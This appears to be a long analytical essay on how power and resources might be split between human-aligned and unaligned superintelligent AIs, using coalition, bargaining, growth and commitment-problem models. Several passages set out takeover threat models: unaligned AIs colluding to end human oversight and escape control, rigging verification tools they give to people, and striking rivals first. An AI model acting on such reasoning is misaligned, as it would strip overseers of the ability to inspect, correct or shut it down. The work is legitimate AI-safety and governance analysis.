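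Thane Ruthenis, who also took part in the exchange, argues that superintelligences would reason alike. There are many ways to reason badly, but AIs that keep improving their reasoning should end up with similar methods. Each could then predict the others much as you could predict a copy of yourself. If they would all gain by turning on humanity and sharing the proceeds honestly, each would work this out and know that the others had too, and they might not need to exchange any messages. People couldn't join such a deal, because they can't follow the reasoning and the AIs can't count on them to reach the same conclusion.

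The deal would depend on the AIs predicting each other very precisely, and it's unclear whether real AIs could do that. They would also still have different goals and resources, so each would want to divide the proceeds by a rule that favours itself.

Ruthenis thinks an alliance could form without any of this. Powerful parties can talk to each other faster and more precisely than they can talk to weak ones. Each extra round of talks gives them another chance to protect their own interests, and by the time the weak party returns to discuss its offer, a rival may have made its would-be partner a better one.

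The AIs would also share an interest in ending human oversight, however much they disagreed about what to do afterwards. As long as people can inspect them and shut them down, none of them can use the world's resources as it likes.

### Does this apply to a human-aligned AI?

A human-aligned AI as capable as the others could predict them and talk to them just as well, because similar reasoning and fast communication come from capability rather than from unaligned goals. Finnveden's claim explicitly excludes cases with an aligned superintelligence. But a human-aligned AI that is much less capable than the others, or that has to stop and consult people during the talks, would have some of the disadvantages Ruthenis expects people to have.

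The unaligned AIs' shared interest in ending oversight is a bigger problem. If they plan to escape human control, they have good reason to exclude a human-aligned AI, because it would probably warn people. But if the AIs already hold all the power, there is no human oversight left to escape. A paperclip maximiser then has little reason to prefer a staple maximiser to a human-aligned AI, since both of them want matter that it could turn into paperclips.

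A human-aligned AI might still be a less attractive partner, because it would refuse to join attacks that kill people. In the simple majority game, if a pair that includes it can secure only 90% of what the two unaligned AIs could secure together, its Shapley value falls from 33% to 30%. At 60%, its value falls to 20%. Above 50%, it isn't certain to be shut out. At 50% or less, the unaligned AIs can shut it out with a stable deal in which they take half each, because it can't offer either of them more than that.

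Some people hope, based on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), that an unaligned superintelligence would leave humans a few stars because sophisticated agents cooperate with one another. The reply is that such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent should defect, since the rock will do the same thing either way. People who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its promises are in the rock's position. The AI decides whether to give them anything after they have already released it, so it can keep everything.

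This seems right about people with nothing left to offer, but a human-aligned AI with its own resources isn't like the rock. It can inspect the other AI, refuse a bad deal, and help only if the other AI will keep its word. The same decision theory then gives an unaligned AI a reason to deal with it, but no reason to include a party whose help isn't needed. So an AI with 15% against others with 60% and 25% still gets nothing.

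Other AIs might also doubt the human-aligned AI's promises. If its owners can retrain it or shut it down after the deal, other AIs can trust it only as far as they trust its owners. Its owners may therefore have to give up some control before it can make a binding promise, and they might reasonably be reluctant to.

### Siding with humans instead

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson asked why unaligned AIs would collude with each other instead of with some group of humans. A single AI that sided with people could expose all the others. People could also promise to pay it under laws they intend to uphold. AIs plotting a takeover are already planning to lie and break the law, so their promises to each other are less credible. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after overthrowing the government.

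A commenter called GideonF gave the example of an unaligned AI that might help humanity defeat two rival AIs in exchange for 80% of the reachable universe, which is much more than it would get from a three-way split.

Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer so much, and noted that giving it away would be a serious loss in itself. He also thought that beyond some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't judge which AIs were misaligned when AIs accused each other. Ruthenis argued that people couldn't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tool it gave them for checking. Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would learn to make useful deals with one another, while people might fail to make their own. He still thought a few people could make a credible offer without the agreement of all humanity, and that an AI with modest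 wants might accept a small offer.

Most of these objections are about what people can't do. A capable human-aligned AI could check accusations and verify deals for them, and it would have its own resources to offer. But it would still need a majority to win. If it and three unaligned AIs are equally strong, it and one partner would have exactly half of the resources, so it would need two partners. Each unaligned AI could get a third from a deal with the other two. If the human-aligned AI offers two of them slightly more than a third each, it can keep slightly less than a third for itself.

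Kokotajlo worries that no human-aligned AI would be strong enough to do this. He agrees that one could help people prepare defences against an unaligned rival, but he fears that an aligned AI six months behind the leader would lose, and that power would already be too concentrated by then. That would be the 60, 25 and 15 case, where no offer from a smaller party matters.

### Robbing small holders

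An AI might also leave a weaker one alone because it doesn't want to be the next victim. AIs that trade and invest need to know that others won't seize what they own. If they rob one small holder, every other holder has to wonder whether its own property is safe. Even a strong AI could become a small holder once newer models overtake it. Young people have a similar reason to object if the state confiscates the savings of everyone over 80.

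A version of this worry arises in the majority game. Suppose the AIs with 40% and 35% rob the human-aligned AI and split its 25% evenly. They now have 52.5% and 47.5%, so the larger one can take everything from its partner. The smaller one should foresee this and refuse to join unless it gets at least 15 of the 25 points, enough to make them equal. But if the shares are 49, 49 and 2, the two larger AIs can split the 2% evenly and stay equal, so the fear of being robbed next doesn't protect the smallest AI.

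The protection also disappears if the robbers can make binding commitments to each other. They could agree on a permanent division, or build a joint successor that serves both, and then neither would have to fear the other. So the better AIs are at making such commitments, the less they need property rules that protect everyone. The property argument is most convincing when AIs can't make them, or when they expect powerful newcomers who aren't yet part of any deal.

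### The division of Africa

People who expect AIs to cut humans out often compare the AIs to the European powers that colonised Africa. These powers were bitter rivals, yet they divided most of the continent among themselves without a major war over it. The rules that kept the peace between Europeans often failed to protect the African rulers who counted on them.

This is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against outsiders and respect each other's property while taking everyone else's. It counts against any hope that unaligned AIs would protect people merely because they distrust one another.

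The partition of Africa is much weaker evidence about people who have a capable representative in the negotiations than about people who have none. No African state had a delegate at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory. Most African states also couldn't match European weapons. Ethiopia, which had a large army with modern rifles, defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent for another four decades.

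Africans had no close counterpart to a human-aligned AI, because no great power wanted what they wanted. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his claim to the Congo as a humanitarian project, won international recognition for it, and then ran the territory on brutal forced labour. An AI that only seemed human-aligned could win a share on people's behalf and use it just as badly.

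## Growth theory: whether the human-aligned share would shrink

Bargaining theory and coalition theory both treat each AI's resources as fixed. But AIs might not reach a bargain until years after the first very capable ones appear, and their shares of resources could change a lot by then. If the human-aligned AIs' resources grew more slowly than the others', they would enter the talks with worse odds in a fight, and the others could more easily leave them out of a coalition.

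### Why the shares might stay the same

The simplest reason to expect stable shares is that a human-aligned AI can do whatever its rivals do. Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide one unit of resources among the players. The rules treat everyone alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. The division can depend on facts nobody knows in advance, such as which metals will be scarce.

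Suppose 99 of 100 players are on one side and one is on the other. The 99 learn the lone player's strategy, including the odds of any random choices, and each independently follows it. All 100 are then in the same position, so each expects the same share, and the 99 together expect 99%. They don't need to know which metals will be scarce, because a bet that is good for the lone player is equally good for them.

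More generally, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the resources, where *k* is any whole number above 1. Half the players can secure half the resources and two thirds can secure two thirds, but a coalition between those sizes can count only on half. Suppose five players start with $1 each and pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays $1, and the others split the money. Two players work together and pick different colours. The other three do best if two of them pick one colour and the third picks the other, which leaves them with $2.50 of the $5. So 60% of the players end up with half the money.

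A group that starts with less than half of the resources has no guarantee. For example, in one game everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and only those who name the most popular number get anything. A majority can secretly agree on a number, which leaves each outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. So the theorem doesn't protect human-aligned AIs if they start with 40% of the world's resources, even though the rules are the same for everyone.

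In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies this result to AI. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans formed 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, they could expect to keep 99%. This requires the strategy-stealing assumption, that each group can match any strategy the AI uses. The influence they gain has to be flexible because humans, unlike a paperclip maximiser, don't yet know what they want in the long run.

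The assumption is most convincing for ordinary ways of getting rich. If an unaligned AI makes money by designing better batteries, an aligned AI can do the same and use the profits for human goals. Other strategies are harder for a minority to copy. For instance, an AI might trade mainly with others that share its goals, which works better if those goals are common. A majority can copy a minority's version of that strategy, but a minority can't copy the majority's. A majority may also be able to stop a minority from doing something harmful, instead of just copying it.

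Copying is little use against a surprise attack, because the victims may see the strategy only when it is too late to use it. The assumption strictly requires only that they had an equally good strategy from the start, such as searching for hidden rivals and disarming them. But if a hidden AI with 1% of the resources has a weapon that nobody can stop, the holders of the other 99% have no comparable option, since they don't know whom to aim at. The argument therefore works only if defences are good enough for growth to matter more than surprise.

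Another difficulty, Taylor points out, is that the best way for an agent to gain resources depends on its circumstances, such as its location. If an unaligned AI gets rich by buying the land next to the only dam, a human-aligned AI can't buy the same land. It has to work out how its rival chose the land and apply that method to its own situation, and it isn't obvious how to do this by watching the rival.

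### How human-aligned AIs could fall behind

Christiano treats the strategy-stealing assumption as a reasonable default, though he doesn't think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which would slow human-aligned AIs down.

He thinks the most important problem is a failure to align capable AIs. If every very capable AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one is a good plan only for someone who wants paperclips. In a milder version, people might know how to align AIs only up to some level of capability, so human-aligned AIs would have to stay at that level while their rivals improve.

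Deferring to people could put an AI at a disadvantage even if alignment succeeds. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill. The user might not even understand a rival's strategy well enough to approve a copy of it. Christiano answered that the user doesn't have to choose the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, the user can tell it to acquire flexible influence and keep that influence under the user's control. This would remove much of the delay caused by deferring to people, but they would have to trust the AI with decisions they can't check.

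A human-aligned AI must also keep people alive by providing food, clean air and a tolerable climate, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have to do. How much this reduces the AI's share depends on whether the amount it uses for people grows with the economy. Suppose two AIs start with 100 units of resources each and double them every year, and the human-aligned one uses 1 unit a year to support people. The first year's unit reduces its eventual resources by 1%, the second by 0.5%, the third by 0.25%, and so on. The total reduction approaches 2%, however many years this continues. If the AIs grew at only 3% a year, using the same amount would eventually reduce its resources by about a third.

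When growth is fast, keeping people alive takes little of what the AI produces, as long as their needs stay fixed. It takes much more if people expect their living standards to rise in step with the economy, because they then need a constant fraction of the AI's output rather than a shrinking one.

People also want to enjoy some of their resources now. If the unaligned AI in the 99-to-1 example spends all its resources on influencing the future and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, and suggests that a majority could recover some of the lost influence by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people invest a tenth of their wealth, let it grow untouched, and consume the rest. But if they keep consuming nine tenths of everything they produce, they grow at only a tenth of the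 AI's rate, and the AI overtakes them after it has doubled between seven and eight times.

Human values also change from one generation to the next. A 16th-century nobleman had no good way to pass on precise wishes for the 21st century, whereas an AI might copy its goal exactly into each successor. Christiano worries less about such changes in values than about alignment. He thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to let values keep changing. Computers can also correct errors by comparing several copies of the same data, so goals stored in them should change randomly far less than genes do.

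Even slow drift would add up, though. If 1% of the human-aligned AIs' resources passed, each time the economy doubled, to AIs that no longer cared about people, a bit more than a third would be gone after 44 doublings. People might also hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, a danger Christiano added to his list in his discussion with Wei Dai.

### The arithmetic of slower growth

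Suppose the unaligned AIs double their resources *n* times before a settlement, and the human-aligned AIs have an alignment cost of *t*, so they give up that fraction of their growth. They then double only *n*(1 − *t*) times. The ratio of their resources to their rivals' is multiplied by

2^(*n*(1 − *t*)) / 2^*n* = 2^(−*nt*)

If the two groups start with equal shares and the rivals double ten times, then at *t* = 1% the human-aligned AIs double 9.9 times. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.93, and their share from 50% to 48%. At *t* = 20%, they double eight times, the ratio falls to a quarter, and their share falls to 20%. In the earlier example of Nash's rule, a 20% share was worth 26% of the settlement instead of half.

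The number of doublings could realistically be much higher than ten. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. It would take about 13 doublings to use as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth provides, and another 31 to use the Sun's entire output, for a total of 44.

| Human-aligned share, starting from 50% | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings | After 44 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
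| *t* = 1% | 48% | 47% | 42% |
| *t* = 5% | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| *t* = 10% | 33% | 20% | 4.5% |
| *t* = 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.2% |

A human-aligned AI that starts out weak becomes weaker. The one with 25% of the resources in the coalition examples would have less than 8% after ten doublings at *t* = 20%.

The ratio depends only on the product *nt*, the number of doublings that the human-aligned AIs lose. An AI loses two doublings if it gives up half its growth for only four doublings, 20% for ten, or 5% for forty. A large cut in growth during the first few years may therefore shrink the human-aligned share no more than a small cut that lasts for the whole expansion.

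### One-off delays

A company might hold its AI back for six months of safety testing and then let it grow at the same rate as everyone else's. With steady exponential growth, its share falls during the pause and then stays constant. If its rivals double every year, the company misses half a doubling, and a 50% share falls to 41%. If they double every month, it misses six doublings, and the same share falls to 1.5%. The same pause therefore reduces the company's share much more if it comes after growth has sped up.

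The share doesn't stay put if growth itself keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility for countries after AI can do all human work. More output would pay for more AIs and robots, and they would produce more output, so the growth rate might rise with the size of the economy. A simple formula for this is

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*T*)

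where *Y*₀ is the starting size, *T* is the time that has passed, and *k* sets the pace.

If *k* = 1 and time is measured in years, an unaligned AI that starts with 1 unit has 10 units after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years. A human-aligned AI that starts with 0.9 units, perhaps because of a short delay, has 4.7 and 8.3 units at those times. Its share of the total falls from 47% to 32%, and then to below 8%. It gives up none of its growth after the start, and its share shrinks only because it starts smaller and smaller economies grow more slowly in this formula.

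This formula makes the rival's resources infinite after a year, so growth would have to slow before then. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect such a large acceleration. Still, if growth accelerates for even part of the period, a small early delay can turn into a large gap.

If a smaller AI trades freely with a larger one, both benefit from the size of their combined economy, so the smaller one need not grow more slowly. But the larger AIs can refuse to trade. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Unaligned AIs with a majority of the world's resources could do this to the human-aligned ones without attacking them, so strong defences wouldn't prevent it. As with robbing small holders, the 51 might decide against this for fear of being left behind next.

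Those who are behind can also copy inventions instead of making their own, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the last century. Copying is literally strategy-stealing, and it tends to shrink a gap opened by a delay. Forethought thinks a leading country could prevent it only with a large and well-coordinated effort. A group of AIs that kept its factories closed to outsiders might find this easier than a country whose companies want to sell abroad. But a human-aligned AI could be very good at reconstructing a machine from a photograph or a sample.

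The same arithmetic can make a very small party dominant. Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines, while everyone else has $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month and everyone else's hardly grew, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought thinks such rapid growth is unlikely soon after AI matches human workers, but later judged it more plausible for the much better AI that might follow. In that case, an unaligned AI that started with a quarter of a percent of the world's resources could have more than half within a year.

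### When a lead becomes permanent

Exponential growth has to end when the resources run out. Suppose an unaligned AI has a temporary lead that gives it 90% of the economy. If nobody can claim new resources, the AI eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. The others reach the same limits later, so the lead disappears and each ends up with a share that depends on how much land, sunlight and material it owns.

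But if the AIs claim the Sun's energy while the lead lasts, the leader might take 90% of it. The others' holdings on Earth would then hardly matter, since so little of that energy reaches Earth. The leader would keep its share even after the others caught up in technology. It might get even more if the first to arrive can keep others out, but Forethought leaves open whether it could. A human-aligned AI could therefore lose far more by falling a year behind just before the claims begin than by falling a year behind a decade earlier, when it would have time to catch up.

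Beyond the solar system, growth can't stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume that spacecraft can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The expansion of the universe also carries distant galaxies away from us, so spacecraft can reach only those within some billions of light-years. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, the shares can change only by trade or force.

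### Values that only expand

Even a human-aligned AI with no technical handicap might lose this race because of its goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this worry in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He expects people to become hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. Parents who are bad at fighting can still hire a security guard to protect the children they love. Human-aligned AIs could serve people in the same way, as long as serving people didn't make them slower than AIs with other goals.

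The most extreme rival Carlsmith considers is an AI with what he calls locust-like values, which wants to expand and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for what it captures. It might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A human-aligned AI wouldn't want to do this, because a burnt galaxy can't support anyone. In the growth formula, the human-aligned AI's alignment cost would come from its values, so better engineering wouldn't remove it.

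A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want to burn the galaxy either, since it needs the matter for paperclips. It and the human-aligned AI might burn a lot of matter racing each other, but both would be better off if they agreed to slow down. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make agreements like this easier. Neither could make such an agreement with the locusts, because the locusts want to burn resources.

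Less exotic rivals could also have an advantage. They might lie and steal when a human-aligned AI wouldn't, or use methods that cause great suffering. They might put no resources into keeping their goals stable, or expand while people were still thinking about what kind of future they want.

When a questioner pointed out that bad values can also be a handicap, Carlsmith conceded that he gets to choose which rival values to consider. Out of all possible goals, it would be surprising if none had an advantage over human ones. The AIs that actually exist might not include any locusts, in which case the worst version of the problem wouldn't arise. But he also sees a steady pressure toward locusts, because an AI that starts to value growth for its own sake, even slightly, may outgrow one that doesn't, and its successors could go further.

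Markets might have the opposite effect. Another questioner suggested that AIs will succeed by giving people what they want, which would make *t* negative for a while. This seems plausible while people are the main customers. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. If unaligned AIs come to own most of the economy, the profitable products will be the ones those AIs want.

Carlsmith's remedy is to stop highly competitive, expansion-loving AIs from appearing, or at least from growing powerful. He admits that this is frightening, because it could require a degree of control that ends in tyranny or stagnation. A commenter on the talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, so ignoring such AIs would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith, who says he isn't an expert on the physics, is surprised at how confident people are about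 space warfare.

### Expand first, help people later

A human-aligned AI can expand almost as fast as locusts, the rivals that care only about expanding, if it waits to create good lives until there is nothing left to claim. Each of its spacecraft would need to carry an instruction to do this, but the instruction might take up only a billionth of the craft's memory and slow it by a trillionth. After the locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the human-aligned craft would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind.

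The human-aligned side's share depends heavily on whether the gap in speed is closer to a trillionth or to 1%. Suppose the two sides start 10 light-years apart, whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and ships can fly past stars that others own. If the human-aligned side is 1% slower, its rival gets around it and confines it to a ball of space about 500 light-years in radius, almost none of the reachable universe. If it is a trillionth slower, the rival would need to travel about 10 trillion light-years to get around it. No spacecraft can reach that far, so the two sides divide the reachable universe about equally.

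To keep the gap that small, the human-aligned AI may have to burn galaxies too. This can be worthwhile early on, when burning one galaxy might win it many others, and the AI can stop near the end, when few are left to win. The locust argument then becomes a concern about how many resources remain in the galaxies it wins. If the human-aligned AI wins half the galaxies but has to burn nine tenths of each to keep up, people get a twentieth of the original resources.

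People make a similar argument about competition on Earth, using two hypothetical AI companies. The first wants power to pass to its AIs and their successors, and the second wants its humans to end up with as much as possible. The second company could be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every value in that range equally likely. If alignment is solved, the second company's AI can seek power exactly as the first one's does, ask its humans later what to do with it, and keep them alive using a negligible share of its resources. Even if the winner takes everything, the second company has almost a 50% chance of winning.

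If alignment isn't solved, the second company might delay by a month to work on it. It then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, its overall chance is 1/6, or a third of what it was. Most of that loss comes from the assumptions that the winner takes everything and the work may fail. If both companies instead kept growing and doubled every year, a month's delay would reduce the second company's share from 50% to about 49%.

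One objection is that the second company's costs might never end. A firm that employs people has higher costs than one that employs only AIs, so investors may prefer the AI-only firm, which can use their money to grow and undercut the other. A country that pays everyone an income could likewise lose ground to one that pays nobody. But the reply about deferring later requires only that some people keep control of AIs that compete as hard as any others, even if everyone loses their job. Those in control could feed everyone else at a small extra cost, though the others could still lose their say in politics as well as their jobs.

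The reply also depends on what the humans ask for. An AI told to gain as much power for them as it can on average can copy almost anything its rivals do, but one told to keep them in charge at every step has to reject plans that would take control from them for even a week. The second instruction is safer if the AI's values might be slightly wrong, but it gives the AI a higher *t*.

### When nearly aligned AIs ruin things together

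Equal growth wouldn't help people if the AIs destroyed what they were competing for. Suppose two AIs each put 90% of their weight on human welfare and 10% on controlling resources. They seem almost fully aligned, but they might compete so ruthlessly that Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Whether this happens depends on the units. Suppose human welfare is worth 1 if Earth stays habitable and 0 if it doesn't, and control of all resources is also worth 1. If neither AI attacks, each gets 0.95, made up of 0.9 for human welfare and 0.05 for controlling half of the resources. An attack would make Earth uninhabitable and give the attacker at most 0.1, so neither AI would want to attack unless it was about 94% sure the other would.

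Now suppose control of everything is worth 1,000, because there is so much to control beyond Earth. If neither AI attacks, each gets 0.9 + 50 = 50.9. An AI that attacks alone gets 100, and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 50. Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and ruin Earth, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had attacked. The weights are still 90% and 10%, but in practice these AIs care mostly about control.

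Both AIs would gain from a binding agreement not to attack, so this is the kind of problem Carlsmith expects coordination to solve. An AI clever enough to take over a planet would probably notice that a deal was available. An AI that chose its actions by predicting what people would approve of might also refrain from attacking, because people wouldn't approve of ruining Earth for a larger share of space. But developers could train an AI to win contests against other AIs without teaching it to make deals, and it might be much better at fighting than at bargaining.

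### How large the cost would have to be

Those who expect shares to persist must assume that human-aligned AIs lose very few doublings. To keep at least 40% after 44 doublings, starting from equal shares, these AIs need an average *t* of no more than about 1.3%. They could also lose a much larger fraction of their growth for a short time. If they lost half their growth during the first doubling and none afterwards, they would keep 41%.

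Those who expect the share to dwindle must assume that human-aligned AIs face a lasting disadvantage. For their share to fall below 5% after 44 doublings, *t* has to average about 10% over the whole period. An early delay could have the same effect, but only if growth kept accelerating or the leaders claimed everything before the human-aligned AIs caught up.

A lasting disadvantage of 10% seems hard to justify if the AIs are truly aligned and people trust them to act alone. Such AIs would have little reason to consume much before the expansion ended, and feeding people would soon take a tiny fraction of their output. The early period is more worrying, because people will probably still need to check their AIs' work. They could bring *t* close to zero by not checking, but if the AIs turned out to be unaligned, people would have lost their entire share to them.

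People who want only Earth can tolerate much slower growth. Their AIs would have to fall about 30 doublings behind the others before their share shrank to the roughly one-billionth that sparing Earth might require. That would require *t* to average nearly 70% over 44 doublings. But long before then, their AIs would be so weak that the others could take what they had. A human-aligned AI that expects to grow more slowly therefore has good reason to seek a binding deal early.

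## Agreements made before the shares change

Suppose a human-aligned AI has a 60% chance of winning a fight today, but expects to grow more slowly than its rival, which would cut that chance to 10%. If a fight would destroy a fifth of all resources, Nash's rule gives the AI 58% of them today and only 18% later. The AI would like to sign an agreement for 58% now, but its rival will be much stronger later and could then ignore the agreement and demand new terms.

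### Why a rising rival's promise is worth little

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used it to explain how two states can go to war even if they agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. An early war may get it more than that peace would.

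One of Fearon's examples is July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't push too hard against Austria in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it, because a stronger Russia could push harder and Austria would have to give way. Fearon claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

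### When fighting now beats waiting

We can combine Fearon's model with the destroyed fraction *c* from the bargaining examples to work out how far a party's chances of winning must fall before it prefers to fight. Suppose the two AIs divide 1 unit of resources in every period. The human-aligned AI would win a fight with probability *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in any later one. A unit in the next period is worth *d* units now, so a unit in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10 if *d* is 0.9.

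If the human-aligned AI fights now, it expects

*p*₁(1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the first period is the whole unit. From the second period on, the rival offers just enough to make fighting pointless, which is *p*₂(1 − *c*) per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d* × *p*₂(1 − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both expressions by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that the human-aligned AI prefers to fight now if

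(*p*₁ − *d* × *p*₂)(1 − *c*) > 1 − *d*

If *p*₁ = 0.6, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1. If the AI's chances will fall only to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.105 × 0.8 = 0.084, and peace holds because the AI expects 4.8 from a fight and can get up to 4.96 by waiting. If its chances will fall to 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.408, and peace fails because the AI still expects 4.8 from a fight but can get at most 1.72 by waiting.

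The dividing line is at about *p*₂ = 0.53. If the chance of winning equals the share of resources, the human-aligned AI can cross that line by falling less than half a doubling behind its rival in one period.

Both sides, including the rising AI, would gain from being able to make a binding agreement. Shares fixed permanently at 0.58 and 0.42 would be worth 5.8 and 4.2, compared with 4.8 and 3.2 from a fight.

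### How much the assumptions matter

The model assumes that both AIs know the odds and value resources linearly, that a fight ends in total victory, and that the balance of power shifts only once. It also lets the rising AI set the later terms, which strongly affects the result. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead has the declining side make the offers, so that side keeps the whole later surplus. The table shows how far the human-aligned AI's chances must fall before it prefers to fight, again with *p*₁ = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2.

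| Who gets the later surplus | Fights if *p*₂ is below (*d* = 0.9) | Fights if *p*₂ is below (*d* = 0.99) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rising unaligned AI | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Each gets half, as under Nash's rule | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| The declining human-aligned AI | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The problem is worse when the AIs are patient. A year matters little to AIs that plan to use the stars for billions of years, so *d* is nearly 1. Whatever the rival hands over before it gets stronger is then trivial compared with what comes later. If the rival also sets the later terms, almost any fall in the human-aligned AI's chances leads to a fight.

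Destructive weapons make the problem milder. Powell shows that bargaining must fail when power shifts by more than the surplus within a single period. For very patient AIs, this means a fall in power of more than *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of everything that a fight would destroy. This threshold is 25 percentage points if a fight would destroy a fifth of everything, and no fall can exceed it if a fight would destroy half.

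If a human-aligned AI counts the deaths in such a fight as an extra loss of 0.3 per period, as in the earlier examples, the dividing line moves only from 0.53 to 0.49. The shift is small because the AI's aversion to those deaths makes fighting now less attractive but also weakens its position in every later negotiation.

I think most people would still forbid their AI to strike first. Its rival could then wait to bargain until the shares have changed. People would avoid the war but lose their best means of getting a deal while their AI is strong.

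### When the payment is itself a source of power

AIs would be dividing chips, power stations and places to collect sunlight, all of which help the owner win a fight, so a concession can lead to further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed.

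The danger is greatest when a single transfer changes the odds a lot. If each transfer changes them only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. An AI that hands over its chips should therefore do it in small batches and keep anything decisive, such as the only factory that makes them.

An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. If attacking first raises each AI's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points, and *c* = 0.2, no division of the resources will keep both from attacking. Repeated dealings don't help, because an AI that has been wiped out can't punish its attacker. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been so large, but an AI that could disable its rival's computers within seconds might have one that large.

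### Promises that the other side can check

The rising AI can reduce the danger by limiting its own growth, or by giving its rival some of the resources that make it strong. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* similarly proposes limiting improvements in AI capabilities to make war between AIs and people less likely. Such a limit works only if others can see whether the AI is keeping to it.

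An enforceable treaty would solve the problem, but a sufficiently powerful party can ignore any treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would become that powerful. One remedy it suggests is a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. An unaligned AI bargaining for itself would need a similar constraint in its goals, such as a strong desire to keep the agreement. It would have to show its rival that the desire is real and that its successors will share it.

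AIs might be able to do this by training themselves to keep a promise and letting others examine the result. But they could use the same ability to make threats and rigid demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that can commit to parts of their bargaining strategy before talks begin. To avoid locking in incompatible demands, each could make its own demand depend on what the other has committed to, but DiGiovanni doesn't assume they will coordinate well enough to succeed.

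The declining side could also make its own commitment to fight later unless it gets the best terms its rival would accept. If its chance of winning falls to 0.4, this commitment raises the value of waiting from 3.88 to 5.68, more than the 4.8 it would get from fighting now. If its chance falls to 0.1, even a perfectly credible commitment raises the value of waiting only to 3.52, because its rival would rather fight than concede more than 28% of the resources.

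Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers several other ways to enforce a deal between great powers. They could grow at the same pace and punish small violations before anyone gained a decisive lead. Between AIs, the unaligned one would have to slow down to the human-aligned one's pace, and it might prefer to risk a fight. The powers could also sign for 20 years and renegotiate near the end, but this is a bad plan for a declining side, which would be weaker by then. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of methods would work, including an AI-run military that both sides build and neither controls.

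### A jointly built successor

The AIs could go further and give everything they own to a new AI that serves both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to a merger between companies, which ends the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires but leaves the problem of keeping managers and staff working for the owners' interests. Two AIs could avoid both problems if their successor had the goals they agreed on. They would need to check this only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

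If the successor holds all the resources and has fixed bargaining weights, neither party can gain or lose power. The human-aligned AI no longer has to trust its rival's promises, because the rival no longer has the means to break them. But the human-aligned AI has to trust the successor completely, because it can't take back the resources it gave up.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, two AIs build such a successor, called Consensus-1. Gatlen, in a reply to the scenario, doubts that AIs could do this. A lead of a few months could leave one AI far more capable than the other, and the weaker one might not be able to tell whether its partner was building the successor honestly. It would demand better terms to make up for the risk, and the stronger AI might refuse. An AI's values might also be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody could copy them into a new one in time.

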